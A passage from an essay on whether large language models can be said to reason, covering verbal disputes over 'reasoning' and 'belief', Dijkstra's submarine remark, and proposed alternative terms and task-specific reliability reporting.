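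Researchers can also look for contradictions. If a model approves of an action but condemns it when the question is reworded with the same meaning, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can say which. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites studies in which slight rewording led models to contradictory ethical judgments, though many of the models it covers are now obsolete. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, since a model can be consistently wrong.

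### What to call a process without beliefs

Other disagreements mostly disappear when the word "reasoning" is replaced with more specific terms. Boghossian denies that machines reason, while Rothschild says a system reasons if it draws good conclusions in many areas without merely memorising them. For arguments about what something is, Chalmers recommends giving each side's definition its own name. If we call Boghossian's "B-reasoning" and Rothschild's "R-reasoning", both philosophers could agree that a good chatbot does R-reasoning but not B-reasoning.

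If asked which of these is *really* reasoning, Chalmers would reply that we can study how people use the word, but that nothing else about the chatbot depends on the answer.

Whether models have beliefs is more complicated, because people also disagree about the word "belief". Chalmers suggests asking what we want beliefs to do, and then which states do it. Whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and whether it later acts on that answer, are factual questions. If a state does some of these things but not others, whether to call it a belief is largely a choice of words.

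A defender of Boghossian could invoke the exception for basic words. Perhaps the idea of having a *reason* for a conclusion is as basic as "good", and no description of what a system does can replace it. Banning "reason" along with "reasoning" would then hide a real disagreement. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* also warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, since this accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. The claim that these two definitions don't conflict is safer than the claim that philosophers have nothing to discuss.

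### Why the choice can still matter

Chalmers accepts that some verbal questions have serious consequences. Whether an act counts as "torture" may depend partly on the definition, but the answer affects how people treat those responsible. Calling something "reasoning" also implies standards that it can be judged by, which is why Boghossian ties reasoning to responsibility. Enterprise AI World objects that language models "do not bear social responsibility for the arguments they generate".

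*Semantic Deception* (2025) calls the description of models as reasoning "not only misleading but potentially dangerous", particularly in law, healthcare and education. Its evidence is an experiment in which models struggled with simple addition when the meanings of symbols interfered. That result is a reason to distrust those models in such work, whatever word is used for what they do. The word "reasoning" could add to the danger by leading people to rely on them anyway.

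For example, suppose a city must give reasons when it refuses a building permit, and an official uses a model to make the decision and write the letter. If the letter counts as the reasoning behind the decision, the applicant can appeal by disproving what it says. But if the model would have refused whatever the letter said, a successful appeal won't correct the cause of the refusal, and the next applicant may have the same problem.

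The objection is right that the choice of word can matter, but that doesn't make one choice true and the other false. The city can find out whether the stated reasons affected the decision, and it can make the official responsible for the outcome, without deciding whether the model reasons.

### Swimming submarines

People impatient with the debate sometimes quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was criticising Alan Turing for looking for criteria to settle the question.

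The comparison works for the question of whether "swim" describes what a submarine does. But engineers know how a submarine moves and can calculate its speed and range without using that word. Nobody understands large language models that well. People who ask whether a model reasons are often asking one of the four factual questions, which would remain open even if they stopped using the word "reason".

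The remark also doesn't imply that names are harmless. Later in the same talk, Dijkstra accused the computer industry of misleading the public, and one of his examples was a company that advertised "Thought Processors".

### Better words, tested on a hard case

The best of Charton and Narayanan's networks calculates correctly for most numbers and fails on rare ones, so neither "reasoning" nor "pattern matching" describes it well. This makes it a useful test for terms proposed to replace them.

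In the statistical sense of "inference" that Højer prefers, the network makes an inference whether its answer is right or wrong, and so would a network that had only memorised examples. The word avoids exaggeration but conveys very little. Højer wants researchers to aim for "logical and systematic inference", but they would then have to argue again about which inferences are logical. His measure of how well a model follows a rule doesn't help either, because it depends on the model's worst answer, and this network would score about as badly as one that was always wrong.

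New or qualified terms can be vague or misleading. Enterprise AI World suggests "reasoning-like performance", which doesn't specify how the performance resembles reasoning. The network, for example, resembles a person in its arithmetic but not in how it decides when to stop. Kambhampati and colleagues call the written steps a "derivational trace" and intend the term to be neutral, but it suggests that the answer derives from the steps, which they doubt. An essay on the website Read the Sequences warns against inventing a new word to replace a banned one, and recommends describing what people can observe and the internal mechanism.

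Długosz and colleagues keep familiar terms but explain that they are "functional metaphors" for processes in the model. This can work if the metaphor identifies the fault. For example, a user told that the network "can only count so far" would know which numbers to worry about.

A scale from pattern matching to reasoning, like the one Kambhampati uses, allows for mixtures, but a single position on it doesn't show what the mixture is. The network would probably be in the middle, because its method for arithmetic is general but its method for deciding when to stop isn't. Bhatia's puzzle solver might be there too, even though the network fails on unusually long calculations and the puzzle solver fails on unusually short puzzles.

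**Reliability by task.** Song and colleagues sort failures into fundamental ones, which come from a model's design and affect many tasks, limitations in particular fields, and robustness failures, where small changes to a question affect the result. They don't try to settle whether models reason, but they still call all of these "reasoning failures" and define the term so broadly that getting a date wrong could count. The network's failure could fit either of the last two categories. This approach is still more useful than the other proposals because it encourages people to report what a model gets wrong and when.

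It also fits Tal Linzen's point that people need a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it. By that standard the network is not good enough for long calculations. Despite its average of 99.7%, it would give wrong answers nearly every time to a user whose numbers all had endings it hadn't learned. Anyone reporting on reliability therefore has to specify which kinds of input the model can handle. Charton and Narayanan could do this because they knew from the mathematics to look at the binary endings. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent would be for contracts or medical records.
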